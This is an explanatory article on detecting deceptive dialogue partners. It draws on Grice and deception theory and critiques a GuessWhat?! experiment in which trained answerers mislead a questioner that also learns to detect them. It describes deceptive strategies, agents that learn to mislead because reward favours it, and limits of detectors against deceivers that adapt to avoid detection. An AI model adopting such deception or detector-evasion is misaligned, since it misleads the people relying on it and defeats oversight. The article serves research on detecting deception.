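# Detecting non-cooperative partners from what they say

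## What a non-cooperative partner is and how detection is scored

In many tasks, one participant has to act on what another says, as when a player in a guessing game relies on answers from the player who knows the secret, or a driver in an unfamiliar town relies on the passenger with the map. A non-cooperative partner is a participant whose behavior works against the task or against the other participant's success in it. The listener is the agent who has to complete the task and judge whether its partner is cooperative, often from the conversation alone.

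Suppose an engineer phones a colleague in a server room and asks whether the cable in port four is firmly in its socket and whether the light above it is green. He answers yes to both, so she rules out the cable and spends an hour on the software. In fact the cable was loose and the light was amber. She can't tell from his answers alone whether he wanted the repair to fail, was looking at port five, or stayed in his chair and said whatever would end the call soonest.

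If he wanted the repair to fail, he deceived her. Deception is communication that the sender means to produce a false belief in the listener, or that reward has selected because it produces one. The second half of the definition covers artificial agents, which can learn to send misleading messages because those messages earn reward, whether or not anyone can establish that the agents intend anything. If he was looking at port five, he was incompetent, because he pursued the shared aim but failed at it. The man who stayed in his chair is harder to classify. He did not want to mislead her about the cable, but he let her believe he had looked. He is still non-cooperative, because he put no effort into the repair and his answers misdirected it.

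Sicilia, Healy and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue*, warn that both saboteurs and idlers, or "bad actors and disinterested parties", can talk to any dialogue system open to the public. They define non-cooperation by its observable effect, the listener's failure to make progress. This means they don't have to infer the speaker's intent, but a sufficiently incompetent helper has the same effect. Their own experiment avoids this problem because they told the human answerers to deceive and so knew which games were non-cooperative, but such labels aren't available outside a laboratory.

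### Grice's maxims

To judge that a partner is not cooperating, we need some idea of what cooperation in talk is. The usual starting point is *Logic and Conversation* by the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975). Grice observed that conversations are normally joint efforts with a purpose or direction that the participants accept. From this he drew the cooperative principle, which says that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose requires at each stage of the exchange. He sorted the more specific rules, called maxims, into four categories, and gave each category a counterpart from practical work to show that these expectations are not unique to language.

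| Category | What the maxims require | Grice's practical counterpart | A violation in the server room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more | A helper who needs to pass four screws passes four, not two or six | Asked which lights are on, the colleague lists the green ones and omits the amber one |
| Quality | Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for | A helper asked for sugar does not hand over salt | He says that the cable is firm while he can see it hanging loose |
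| Relation | Be relevant | A helper does not offer a good book to someone mixing a cake | Asked about the cable, he talks about the air conditioning |
| Manner | Be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly | A helper makes plain what he is contributing and does it with reasonable dispatch | He says that the cable looks "more or less the way it does" |

The two maxims of quality separate the three explanations of the phone call fairly well. A saboteur says what he believes is false. An idler says something he has no evidence for, though it may turn out to be right. The man looking at the wrong port believes what he says and thinks he has evidence for it, so he doesn't knowingly break either maxim, although his answer is as false as the saboteur's. The three differ in what they believe and what evidence they have for it, and the engineer can't observe either over the phone.

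A speaker can depart from a maxim in good faith. Grice lists four ways of failing to fulfil one. A speaker may violate it quietly, which can mislead the listener. He may opt out openly, for example by saying that his lips are sealed. He may face a clash between maxims, where he cannot be as informative as the listener needs without saying more than he has evidence for. Or he may flout the maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for a further meaning, as with irony. Only the quiet violation is of much use to a deceiver, so a detector that counted every departure would also flag people who are joking, keeping a confidence or admitting that they do not know.

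A conflict of interest is also not enough to make a partner non-cooperative. In Grice's example, two people mending a car may each plan to drive off in it and leave the other stranded, yet still cooperate fully on the repair. Cooperation requires a common immediate aim, and they have one. A listener who discovers that its partner has rival interests has therefore learned something about the partner's motives, but nothing yet about its conduct.

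Grice thought listeners assume cooperation because people learn as children to talk cooperatively and keep doing so, and because telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. He called this answer dull and hoped to show that anyone who cares about exchanging information, or about influencing others and being influenced, has reason to follow the maxims, but he was not sure he could. Even if he could, the argument would give a deceiver a reason to look cooperative, since an obviously unhelpful speaker influences nobody. Burgoon, Buller and colleagues (1996), in *Deceptive realities*, say that adherence to Gricean principles is among the things that may incline listeners to accept a deceiver's version of reality.

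The setting also limits which maxims a partner can break. In the game Sicilia and colleagues study, the answerer can reply only yes, no or not applicable, which leaves little room to be long-winded or obscure. They therefore find violations of quality (deceitful answers) and relation (uninformative ones), while quantity and manner hardly apply. A partner who writes in full sentences has many more ways to mislead.

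### Falsification, concealment and equivocation

The communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory treats deceit as an exchange in which each party adjusts to the other. It distinguishes three forms of deceit by what the deceiver does. Keene (2020), in *Interpersonal deception theory*, summarises them as falsification (making an untrue statement), concealment (hiding the truth or deliberately leaving out facts) and equivocation (avoiding a statement altogether, for instance by changing the subject). Equivocation also includes vague speech meant to mislead. In all three, the sender intends the listener to end up with a false belief.

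The three forms correspond roughly to Grice's categories. Falsification breaks quality, concealment breaks quantity, and equivocation breaks manner or relation. This is useful mainly as a reminder that concealment and equivocation don't require a false sentence. If a colleague lists every green light but omits the amber one, a fact-checker who knew everything about the room would still pass each of his statements.

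In *Interpersonal deception*, the seventh paper of a series with that title, Buller, Burgoon and colleagues (1994) tested whether falsification, concealment and equivocation affect a speaker's behaviour in the same way. They studied interviews with two groups of adults, novices and military intelligence instructors. The researchers made half of the interviewers suspicious beforehand, and all of the interviewers followed a standard list of questions. The interviewees answered two questions truthfully and then falsified, concealed or equivocated. Afterwards the participants rated each other, and trained coders measured nonverbal behaviour.

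No clear general profile of deception emerged. Behaviour depended heavily on the form of deceit, the interviewer's suspicion and how well the two people knew each other. Participants rated equivocation as the most brief, vague and hesitant of the three forms and falsification as the least, so a listener who watches for short, evasive answers would tend to notice equivocators and overlook outright liars. Coders, however, found that interviewees suppressed their bodily activity best when equivocating and worst when falsifying. A detector may therefore do well against one form and badly against another, and a single score that pools the forms can hide this.

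### Three tasks that go by the name of detection

Published figures for "detecting deception" come from tasks that differ a good deal, and a figure from one says little about another.

In the simplest test, a judge hears or reads one statement, decides whether the speaker is being honest, and moves on to the next. Much of the older research worked this way. Keene notes that participants mostly received one-way communication and hardly interacted with the speaker. People in research settings are often right only 50 to 60 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

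Judging a partner over a whole conversation is a different problem from judging a single sentence. A deceiver can tell the truth most of the time and lie once, when it matters, while an honest partner can be wrong several times. But the judge also has more material. Two answers that look harmless alone may contradict each other, and an analyst with a transcript can go back and compare them.

A listener who takes part in the conversation must judge their partner while following the exchange, choosing what to say next and getting on with the task. *Interpersonal deception: II*, an earlier paper in the same series, compared such participants with outside observers. Fifty observers each watched recordings of two interviews in which the interviewee either told the truth or deceived. The interviewers judged the interviewees more truthful than the observers did, and were less accurate at detecting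 deceit. In a further experiment, *Does participation affect deception success?*, friends or strangers took turns lying and telling the truth to a partner, in either dialogue or monologue. Deceivers managed their content, fluency and demeanour better in dialogue than in monologue, and their partners detected them less accurately.

Both experiments used people, and their faces and voices were part of the evidence in at least the recorded interviews, so the size of the disadvantage may differ for agents that exchange text. There are still fairly general reasons to expect a disadvantage, since running a conversation takes effort and a deceiver who gets feedback can improve. But the inside listener can ask questions. In Sicilia and colleagues' model, the way the questioner asks determines which conversations it will see, and so what evidence it can learn from. Whether this advantage outweighs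 the drawbacks is an empirical question.

The inside listener also needs two scores, while the outside judge needs only one. Task error is the share of games in which the listener gets the shared task wrong. Detection error is the share in which it misjudges whether its partner is cooperative. The two rates can differ because a listener may detect a non-cooperative partner and still fail to find the right answer.

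### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Detection error itself mixes two kinds of mistake. A miss is taking a non-cooperative partner for a cooperative one. A false alarm is the reverse. How much each contributes to the total depends on the base rate, which is the share of partners who are non-cooperative before anybody has said anything:

detection error = base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

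Here the miss rate is the share of non-cooperative partners whom the detector passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cooperative partners whom it flags. Neither of them answers the question that a listener has after a warning, which is how likely this particular partner is to be non-cooperative. For that one needs Bayes' rule. With N for a non-cooperative partner, C for a cooperative one and F for a flag, it reads:

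P(N given F) = P(F given N) × P(N) / [P(F given N) × P(N) + P(F given C) × P(C)]

The numerator is the share of all partners who are both non-cooperative and flagged. The denominator is the share of all partners whom the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.

If 5% of partners are non-cooperative, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the results for 1,000 partners are as follows.

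| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Cooperative | 95 (false alarms) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged partners, 40 are deceivers, or about 30% (0.04 / 0.135 in the formula). More than two thirds of the accusations are false, even though the detector correctly classifies about four in five deceivers and nine in ten innocent partners. This happens because there are so many innocent partners that a tenth of them outnumber four fifths of the deceivers. At this base rate and an 80% catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 4.2% for most flags to be correct.

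The flag still raises the probability of non-cooperation from 5% to 30%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to just over 1%. A second flag on the same partner would raise it to about 77%, provided that any errors in the two flags are independent. This is why it helps to judge whole conversations rather than single statements. But the independence condition is hard to meet. The man looking at port five gives two wrong answers for one innocent reason, and a detector that counts them as separate evidence will wrongly classify him as non-cooperative.

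Overall accuracy does not show most of this. The detector in the example judges 895 of the 1,000 partners correctly, so its accuracy is 89.5%. A detector that never flags anybody would score 95% without catching any non-cooperative partners. If half of all partners were non-cooperative, the first detector's accuracy would drop to 85%, but its flags would be more reliable, with almost nine in ten correct.

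Sicilia and colleagues set the base rate in their experiments, varying the share of non-cooperative games from run to run. They report detection error as a single figure that counts misses and false alarms equally. If half the partners are deceivers, an error of 15% could mean that the listener misses 30% of the deceivers and accuses nobody falsely, or that it catches every deceiver but also accuses 30% of the honest partners. Readers need the two rates separately to tell these listeners apart, and they need the base rate of a new setting to apply either result there. That base rate depends on how a non-cooperative partner is defined, and is higher if the definition includes idlers as well as saboteurs.

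## A guessing game in which the answerer may be lying

Sicilia and colleagues measured task error and detection error in the same conversations, using a guessing game about pictures. In one game, the picture shows a dining table, an orange, an apple and some cups, and the secret object is the table. The questioner asks yes/no questions to find the object, but the uncooperative answerer's replies lead the questioner to pick the orange. The questioner also has to guess whether the answerer was cooperative.

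The game is adapted from *GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016), a cooperative game designed for research on computer vision and dialogue. Both players see a picture containing three to twenty objects, but only the answerer knows which one is secret. The answerer can reply yes, no or not applicable to each question. When the questioner is ready to guess, it sees a list of the objects and picks one. The most efficient strategy is to halve the remaining candidates with each question, so sixteen objects take four questions. People's questioning fell somewhere between this and naming the objects one by one.

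De Vries and colleagues collected 155,280 of these games from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The players found the object in 84.6% of the games, picked a wrong one in 8.4% and left the rest unfinished. They had good reason to cooperate, because they earned bonuses for making few mistakes and were banned if other players reported them enough times.

In the modified game, the answerer is randomly assigned to be cooperative or non-cooperative before play begins. A non-cooperative answerer tries to make the questioner miss the object, by any means. The questioner doesn't know which type it is facing. It makes its two guesses at the same time, so it can't use the outcome of one to improve the other.

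### The human deceivers

To find out how people mislead in this game, Sicilia and colleagues recruited native English speakers online and paid them $15 an hour to play the non-cooperative answerer. Each participant saw a picture and a cut-out of the secret object, and had to lead an automated questioner away from that object. The questioner had learned to find objects by imitating the original human games, in which answerers were honest, and it had no means of detecting deception.

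The result was a corpus of 3,746 deceptive dialogues that look much like honest ones on the surface. They average 4.99 questions, against 5.11 in the original corpus, but this similarity means little because the questioner decides when to stop and learned to do so from honest games. The answers are more informative. The deceivers said yes 46% of the time, no 52% and not applicable 2%, compared with 45.6%, 52.2% and 2.2% for the original players. A listener could not tell the two groups apart by counting yeses and noes, even over many games.

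The questioner found the object in only 19% of the deceptive games. Sicilia and colleagues compare this with a 52.3% success rate in cooperative play, taken from *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (Strub, de Vries and colleagues, 2017). But that figure belongs to a better questioner, which had been trained further by reward, while the one the human deceivers faced had only learned by imitation. Strub and colleagues report success as a percentage of human performance, which they put at 84.4%, so the figures below are converted to plain success rates.

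| Questioner | Answerer | Object found |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Honest human | 84.4% |
| Automated, trained by imitation and reward | Honest, automated | 52.3% |
| Automated, trained by imitation only | Honest, automated | 38–45%, depending on how it selects its words |
| Automated, trained by imitation only | Deceptive human | 19% |
| Random choice from the list | None | 17.1% |

With the weaker questioner as the reference, deception reduced performance by about 19 to 26 percentage points rather than 33. This comparison still isn't quite like for like, because the honest answerer in the third row is a program that makes many mistakes. Honest people would probably have helped the same questioner more, so the drop from deception would be larger. Nobody seems to have run that comparison.

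The 19% is also close to what a player would get by picking from the list without reading the dialogue. If every deceiver had steered the questioner to one particular wrong object, the questioner would have been right much less often than chance. So the answers mostly deprived a trusting questioner of information, but didn't reliably convince it of a specific falsehood. A listener who knew how the answerer was lying might still have learned something from the answers.

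### Three ways to mislead with yes and no

Sicilia and colleagues identified three main strategies by reading the dialogues and talking to the participants. Some participants gave the same answer to every question, which the researchers call spamming. Others worked out the true answer and said the opposite (absolute contradiction). A third group chose a different object in the picture and answered as if it were the secret one (alternate goal objects).

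One of the original honest games shows how these strategies differ. The questioner was looking for a particular cow among several. The first column of answers below gives the honest answerer's replies, and the other columns show what each strategy would have produced if the questions had stayed the same.

| Question | Honest | Spamming | Contradiction | Answering for the big cow in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
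| Is it a cow? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Is it the big cow in the middle? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cow on the left? | No | No | Yes | No |
| On the right? | Yes | No | No | No |

The contradictor soon gives inconsistent answers, saying that the object is not a cow but is the big cow in the middle. These answers are still the most useful of the three to a listener who understands the strategy, because reversing each one recovers the truth. The spammer gives the same answers whatever the secret is, so a listener can't work out the secret from them. The answers in the last column all describe a real object in the picture, so a listener who can't see the secret may notice nothing wrong.

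The researchers automatically counted only one strategy, spamming. They searched for dialogues in which all the answers were identical and found that 19% of the corpus matched. (The questioner's success rate is also 19%, by coincidence.) The count is rough. If answers were drawn independently in the proportions of the corpus, about 6% of five-question dialogues would have identical answers by chance, so some of these participants may not have been spamming. The search also misses anyone who spammed for only part of a game. Sicilia and colleagues give no counts for the other two strategies, so we don't know how many participants used the hardest one to catch.

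### Training the players

For the main experiment, the researchers replaced the people with neural networks, because training a questioner by reward takes far more games than they could collect by hand. The automated questioner has three parts. A question generator writes each question from the picture and the dialogue so far. At the end, a guesser picks the object and a detector classifies the answerer. Both use the dialogue and the category and position of each object.

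The guesser was trained on the original human games, and Sicilia and colleagues then kept it unchanged for the rest of the experiment. It never receives the detector's verdict, so it treats every answer as honest, even when the detector has correctly identified a contradictor.

The honest answerer also learned from the original games. It sees only the secret object and the latest question. When de Vries and colleagues tried various inputs for such a network, it did best with the question and the object's category and position, and adding the picture made it slightly worse. Even the best version disagreed with the human answer on 21.5% of questions. If those errors were independent, about 70% of its five-answer dialogues would contain at least one, so the detector can't identify a liar from a single false answer.

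Sicilia and colleagues trained the deceptive answerer on the 3,746 human dialogues. They trained four versions with different inputs, and most of their results use the version that receives the secret object and the whole dialogue.

They then used reinforcement learning in training games to improve the question generator. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and adjusts itself based on the reward it receives.

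1. The program draws the answerer's type at random, with a fixed probability of non-cooperation, and draws a picture and a secret object from the original corpus.
2. The question generator and the chosen answerer go through five questions and answers.
3. The guesser names an object and the detector names a type.
4. The question generator receives a reward that depends on whether these guesses were right. Training makes the wording of well-rewarded dialogues more likely in future games and that of badly rewarded dialogues less likely.

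The detector learns during the same games, but more directly, because the program gives it the answerer's true type after each game. It has to learn alongside the question generator because every change in the questions changes the dialogues it has to judge. Neither answerer learns during this stage.

### Comparing the rewards

The experiment turns on what to put into the fourth step. A questioner that wants to find both the object and the liars might need to divide its five questions between the two jobs. Sicilia and colleagues trained separate questioners with three different rewards to see whether this was so. In the first two cases the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and the third averages them, which gives:

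- expected reward for finding the object = 1 − task error
- expected reward for identifying the type = 1 − detection error
- expected reward for the average = 1 − (task error + detection error) / 2

The object reward leads the questioner to choose questions only for what they reveal about the object, and to ask none to test the partner. The researchers had expected these questions to test the partner as well, because a theorem links detection error to task error.

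Sicilia and colleagues compared the three with random guessing and with a questioner that only imitated human questions, without reinforcement learning. Each test used the same 23,000 or so picture-and-object pairs, but the share of non-cooperative partners varied. They plot the error rates but state few of them in the text, where they mostly rank the questioners.

| Questioner | Task error | Detection error |
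|---|---|---|
| Object reward (task-first) | 48.8% when all partners are cooperative, 75.6% against the main deceptive answerer | Far below random guessing, and below the questioner without reinforcement learning |
| Type reward | Consistently above the questioner without reinforcement learning, and almost as high as random guessing when non-cooperative partners are common | No rate or ranking in the text |
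| Average of the two | Between the other two rewards, a "good middle ground" | Described by the same phrase |
| No reinforcement learning | Below the type reward | Above the object reward |
| Random guessing | 82.9% on the original corpus | 50% if it is a coin toss |

So task-first questioning helps with detection, although nothing in its reward refers to the partner. But when the researchers discuss detection error in the text, they compare the object reward with the two baselines, not with the reward that aims at detection directly. They conclude that task-first questioning is effective at exposing non-cooperative partners, which doesn't mean that it exposes more of them than any other way of asking.

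Better questions about the object probably make a liar easier to detect because they increase the difference between honest and deceptive dialogues. In Strub and colleagues' cooperative version of the game, the questioner trained by imitation tended to repeat itself, in one case asking four times whether the object was a ball and getting the same no each time. After reinforcement learning, the questioner given the same picture tried other kinds of object, asked about position and found a red chair. It also favoured questions about category and simple location, which the honest answerer is expected to get right. An honest partner's answers to such questions will more often point to a single object, whereas a deceiver's answers don't improve in the same way.

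The task errors fit this explanation. Sicilia and colleagues found that error with non-cooperative partners stayed relatively stable across questioners. Better questioning therefore reduced error mainly with cooperative partners, as the theorem requires.

The type reward's failure at the task is less surprising, because the questioner earned nothing for finding the object. A suspicious player could ask whether the secret object is in the picture at all. An honest answerer has to say yes, so a no would expose a liar, but neither answer helps to find the object. The researchers don't analyse the questions that each reward produced, so it is unclear whether the trained questioner asked anything like this. But it ended up worse at the task than a questioner with no reinforcement learning, so training for detection seems to have displaced some of the useful questioning that the questioner had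 learned from people.

The comparison may also have favoured the object reward. The guesser was already competent when reinforcement learning began, so the object reward was informative from the first game. The type reward depended on a detector that was still learning, so early in training the questioner could ask a revealing question and receive no reward because the detector could not yet interpret the reply. Training was also short, with 10 passes through the data compared with the 80 used by Strub and colleagues. A longer run or a pretrained detector might have made the type reward more effective.

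Successful detection also did little to help with the shared task. If half the partners were deceivers and the two task errors in the table carried over, the task-first questioner would still miss the object in about 62% of games. A perfect detector would not change that, since the guesser doesn't use its output. A guesser that did could, for example, reverse the answers of a suspected contradictor. Sicilia and colleagues didn't build one, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a listener could recover after detecting deception.

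### Deceivers with nothing to hide

The human participants had to mislead the questioner, but they did not have to pass as cooperative. The questioner was not judging them, and they were paid by the hour, so answering no to everything was an easy way to do the job, though it would have been foolish in front of someone deciding whether to trust them. At least part of the corpus therefore records undisguised obstruction, and the deceptive answerer learned to imitate it.

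This answerer then stayed the same while the detector learned to recognise it. A real deceiver who kept getting caught would change tactics, perhaps by answering for a different object instead of spamming. Researchers could test this by training the answerer too, rewarding it for misleading the questioner and penalising it for being detected. Until someone does, the detection results apply to deceivers who don't try to avoid detection.

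The detector also had the advantage of being tested on the same deceptive answerer it was trained on, although the pictures were new. It was never tested on human deceivers. Sicilia and colleagues used their whole corpus to train the answerers and ran all their tests on newly generated dialogues, so there is no figure for how well the detector would have done on the original 3,746 games.

The detector may also have learned to tell two programs apart rather than honesty from deceit. The honest answerer learned from a corpus some forty times as large and sees only the latest question, while the deceptive one sees the whole dialogue and was trained with a slightly different procedure. Either could have picked up habits that have nothing to do with cooperation but help the detector. A good control would be another honest answerer with the same design as the deceptive one, trained on 3,746 honest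 games. If the detector flagged this answerer too, it would be responding to the design or to the small amount of training data. The researchers report no such control.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline for detection when most partners are of one type, because a detector can then easily beat a coin toss by giving every partner the same verdict. The comparison with the questioner that had no reinforcement learning is more demanding, and it is the one that supports the claim about task-first questioning.

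Each point in the results plot comes from a single run. With 23,000 test games, the random choice of games would change an error rate by less than one percentage point in most cases. But the result of reinforcement learning also depends on its random starting values and the order of the training games, and the size of that effect can't be estimated from one run. The ranking on the shared task is still fairly reassuring, because the type reward did consistently worse than no reinforcement learning as the share of non-cooperative partners changed. Small gaps between individual points are less reliable.

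### Whether memory helps a deceiver

The paper also claims that automated deceivers mislead better when they can use the dialogue history, and small gaps matter most for this claim. This would be a difference between lying and telling the truth, since an honest answerer in this game can deal with each question separately. It sounds plausible, because someone who invents answers has to remember what they have already said. Sicilia and colleagues tested it by pairing their four deceptive answerers with the task-first questioner.

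| What the deceptive answerer sees | Questioner's task error |
|---|---|
| Secret object and latest question | No more than 74.9%, with 95% confidence |
| The same, plus the whole dialogue | 75.6% |
| The same, plus the picture | 75.7% |
| The same, plus both | 75.2% |

The first row gives an upper limit on the true error, which the researchers calculated by adding a margin to the error they measured. The other three figures exceed this limit by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious method that adds somewhat more than one point for about 10,000 games. The measured error was therefore probably between 73% and 74%, and the actual gaps about 1.5 to 2 points.

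Gaps of that size are unlikely to come only from the choice of test games. They could still come from training, because the researchers describe only one answerer of each kind, and a second trained with the same inputs might differ from the first by as much. The pattern across the rows also fits poorly with the idea that extra information makes a better liar, since the answerer that saw both the dialogue and the picture misled the questioner slightly less than the ones that saw only one of them. And because the measure is task error, even a solid difference would show only that memory helps to mislead a trusting listener, not whether it helps a deceiver avoid detection.

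All four were also less effective than the people they imitated. The questioner found the object in about 24 to 26% of games against them, compared with 19% against the human participants, although the questioner used in the automated games was stronger. This is likely in part because a single network had to imitate thousands of games by people with different strategies. A human spammer has already decided to say no to everything, but the network has to infer which strategy to imitate from the dialogue so far, and without the dialogue it can only produce a blend. If so, the dialogue history may help the network to imitate people consistently, which does not mean that it helps a liar to keep a story straight.

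### Later work

The experiment appears to have no published replication, and no extension in which the deceiver learns to avoid detection. Some later papers use the same game or a similar one for other purposes. *LEATHER* (2022), a framework for training dialogue systems to produce more human-like text, uses GuessWhat?! as its running example, but its answerer is always cooperative.

*Pointing out Human Answer Mistakes in a Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2023) cites Sicilia and colleagues and examines the related problem of answerers who are honest but wrong. The researchers randomly sampled 2,300 failed dialogues from the original games, removed those with very small target objects, and examined where the human answerers had gone wrong. Combining such games with the deceptive corpus would give a harder and more realistic test than either alone, because a detector would have to separate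 people who lie from people who misread the picture.

The most similar recent work is *Lying to Win* (2026), in which a language model plays the answerer in a version of Twenty Questions. Each game uses one of ten categories with three to five objects. The model first answers yes/no questions about the properties of its object, and these answers determine which objects it could still honestly have in mind. The researchers then split the game into parallel versions and check automatically whether the model's later answers fit its earlier ones. They can therefore see what the same answerer does when the same conversation continues in different ways, which the questioner in GuessWhat?! never can.

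## The theorem linking task failure to detection

Sicilia and colleagues expected task-first questions to expose deceivers because of Theorem 4.1 in their paper. The theorem puts an upper limit on detection error that depends on how often guessers get the shared task wrong. They summarize it as "non-cooperative agents reveal themselves by their non-cooperation", especially when the agents do a lot of damage.

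The idea comes from research on domain adaptation, which studies how well a program trained on one kind of data works on another. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then adapted for a new user. They show that the filter's error on the new email is limited by its error on the old email, the difference between the two sets, and the combined error of the best single filter for both. They measure the difference by how much more often pairs of filters disagree on one set than on the other. They also show that one can estimate this kind of difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart, where fewer mistakes indicate a larger difference.

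Sicilia and colleagues treat honest and deceptive dialogues as two sets, so telling the sets apart is the same as detecting the partner's type. Ben-David and colleagues used the difference between two sets to bound error at the task, whereas Sicilia and colleagues use error at the task to bound the detector's error.

### Statement of the theorem

The theorem involves two guessers, o and o′. Both see the same dialogue and name an object, but they may interpret the answers differently. In words, the detection error is at most the share of non-cooperative games, plus the task error of the first guesser, minus the "cooperation gap" of the second, plus an allowance for limited data. In symbols:

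detection error ≤ p + t(o) − g(o′) + v

- p is the share of non-cooperative games in the sample.
- t(o) is the task error of guesser o over all games. Its error is t(o, N) in games with non-cooperative partners and t(o, C) in games with cooperative ones.
- g(o′) is the cooperation gap of guesser o′, defined as p × t(o′, N) − (1 − p) × t(o′, C).
- v is the allowance for limited data, which shrinks towards zero as the number of games grows.

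The cooperation gap is a guesser's error rate with liars minus its error rate with honest partners, each weighted by how common those partners are. The task-first questioner in the experiment had a task error of 75.6% against the main deceptive answerer and 48.8% with honest partners. If half the partners are liars, its gap is 0.5 × 0.756 − 0.5 × 0.488 = 0.134. If 5% are liars, the same error rates give −0.43. The gap can therefore be negative just because liars are rare, even when they raise the error rate.

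The inequality holds for every pair of guessers in a chosen family, such as all possible settings of one neural network. Sicilia and colleagues note that it is tightest when o has the lowest task error and o′ has the largest gap.

The theorem requires the detector to come from a family that includes every rule of the form "flag the partner if these two guessers disagree", and to make the fewest mistakes on the sample of any detector in that family. The games must also be independent, and the questioner's choice of questions must not change the share of non-cooperative partners. This last condition holds in the experiment, but it might fail in public use if awkward questions made deceivers hang up.

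The theorem requires a finite list of possible answers to the task and two types of partner. It does not depend on pictures or yes/no answers, so Sicilia and colleagues suggest that it could also apply to a banking assistant that asks questions to find out which account a customer wants.

### Proof

The proof uses a simple detector built from any two guessers, which calls the partner a liar whenever the guessers name different objects. The best detector in the family makes no more mistakes on the sample than this one, so an upper limit on the simple detector's mistake count also applies to the best detector.

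Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 games, the partner lies about colour but tells the truth about position. Guesser o relies mostly on answers about position, and guesser o′ relies mostly on answers about colour.

| | Errors in 500 honest games | Errors in 500 games with liars |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser o (position) | 50 | 100 |
| Guesser o′ (colour) | 50 | 450 |

The rule raises a false alarm when the guessers disagree in an honest game. Only one object is right, so each disagreement means at least one guesser is wrong. The guessers made 100 errors in total in these games, so the rule raises at most 100 false alarms.

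The rule misses a liar when the guessers agree. With liars, o′ is wrong in 450 games and o in 100, so o′ is wrong and o is right in at least 350. The guessers disagree in all of these games, so the rule flags them and misses at most 150 liars. Including its mistakes in the other games, the rule makes at most 250 mistakes in 1,000 games, or 25%.

The theorem gives the same figure. Guesser o has an overall task error of 0.15, and o′ has a cooperation gap of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. So the limit is 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.40 = 0.25, before the allowance for limited data.

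The general argument has the same steps. Let D(N) be the share of non-cooperative games in which the guessers disagree, and D(C) the same share for cooperative games.

1. The rule misses a share 1 − D(N) of the liars and falsely flags a share D(C) of the honest partners. Its error is p × (1 − D(N)) + (1 − p) × D(C).
2. Disagreement with liars is at least the difference between the guessers' errors: D(N) ≥ t(o′, N) − t(o, N).
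3. Disagreement with honest partners is at most the sum of their errors: D(C) ≤ t(o, C) + t(o′, C).
4. Substituting both into the first step gives a limit of p − p × [t(o′, N) − t(o, N)] + (1 − p) × [t(o, C) + t(o′, C)].
5. The terms for o add up to its overall task error, and the terms for o′ add up to minus its cooperation gap. The result is p + t(o) − g(o′).

Steps 2 and 3 are the triangle inequality for classification error. Here, the distance between two guessers is the rate at which they disagree, and each guesser's error is its distance from the truth. The distance between two points can't be longer than a detour through a third. Sicilia and colleagues credit this inequality to Ben-David's group and to Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, in *Learning from Multiple Sources*.

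### The allowance for limited data

The steps above concern mistakes on the sample, and a detector may do worse on new games. The allowance v covers this difference:

v = (4 + √(d × ln(2em / d))) / (δ × √(2m))

Here m is the number of games, e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and δ is the tolerated probability that the inequality fails. The VC dimension of the detector family, d, is a standard measure of the family's flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

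The allowance goes to zero as the number of games grows, but very slowly. With 23,000 games, about the number in the experiment's test set, and δ = 0.05, it is 0.69 even for a family with a VC dimension of 1. For a dimension of 1,000 it is about 6.9, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.05 at that dimension would take about 1.3 billion games.

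Part of the problem is the method of proof. Wu's *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* (2019) derives the same expression by bounding the average difference between sample error and true error, then using Markov's inequality to turn that average into a probability. Markov's inequality is general but crude, and it puts δ in the denominator. A stronger version of the result, which Wu states without proof, has an allowance proportional to √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m). For a dimension of 1,000 and the same 23,000 games, this allowance is 0.21 times an unspecified constant.

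Sicilia and colleagues ignore the allowance when they interpret the theorem, and acknowledge that limits of this kind are notoriously loose. The rest of this section also ignores the allowance, which favours the theorem.

### "Effective" deceivers and better questions

The theorem compares errors for a given way of asking questions, but to choose a reward, Sicilia and colleagues needed to know how the limit changes when the questions improve. A change in questions that lowers the task error for o reduces one term, but it might also shrink the cooperation gap of o′, which raises the limit.

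Suppose again that half the partners are liars, and that new questions make both guessers better at dealing with them.

| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error of o with liars | 30% | 10% |
| Error of o′ with liars | 90% | 30% |
| Error of either guesser with honest partners | 10% | 10% |
| Limit on detection error | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Both guessers are better at the task, but the limit has risen because they now disagree less about the liars.

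*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example of the same problem. In domain adaptation, two datasets are often transformed until they look alike, so that a classifier trained on the first will work on the second. In the paper's example, the inputs lie between −1 and 0 in the first dataset and between 1 and 2 in the second, and a single rule classifies both perfectly. The transformation moves both onto the range from 0 to 1, where the datasets look identical but have opposite correct labels at every point. Any rule is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one dataset, and reducing its error on the first raises its error on the second by the same amount. The two terms of the limit that a developer can measure are as small as possible, but the third, the combined error of the best rule for both datasets,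 has risen from 0 to 1. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also warns that making the datasets look alike is not enough.

Sicilia and colleagues avoid this problem with an assumption about the deceiver. They call a non-cooperative partner effective if, given enough games, a guesser's error against it changes by no more than a small amount ε, whatever the questioner asks. The idea is that nobody makes much progress in a conversation without cooperation. The name is a little misleading, since the error must be stable but need not be high. A partner who caused only 5% errors regardless of the questions would also count as effective.

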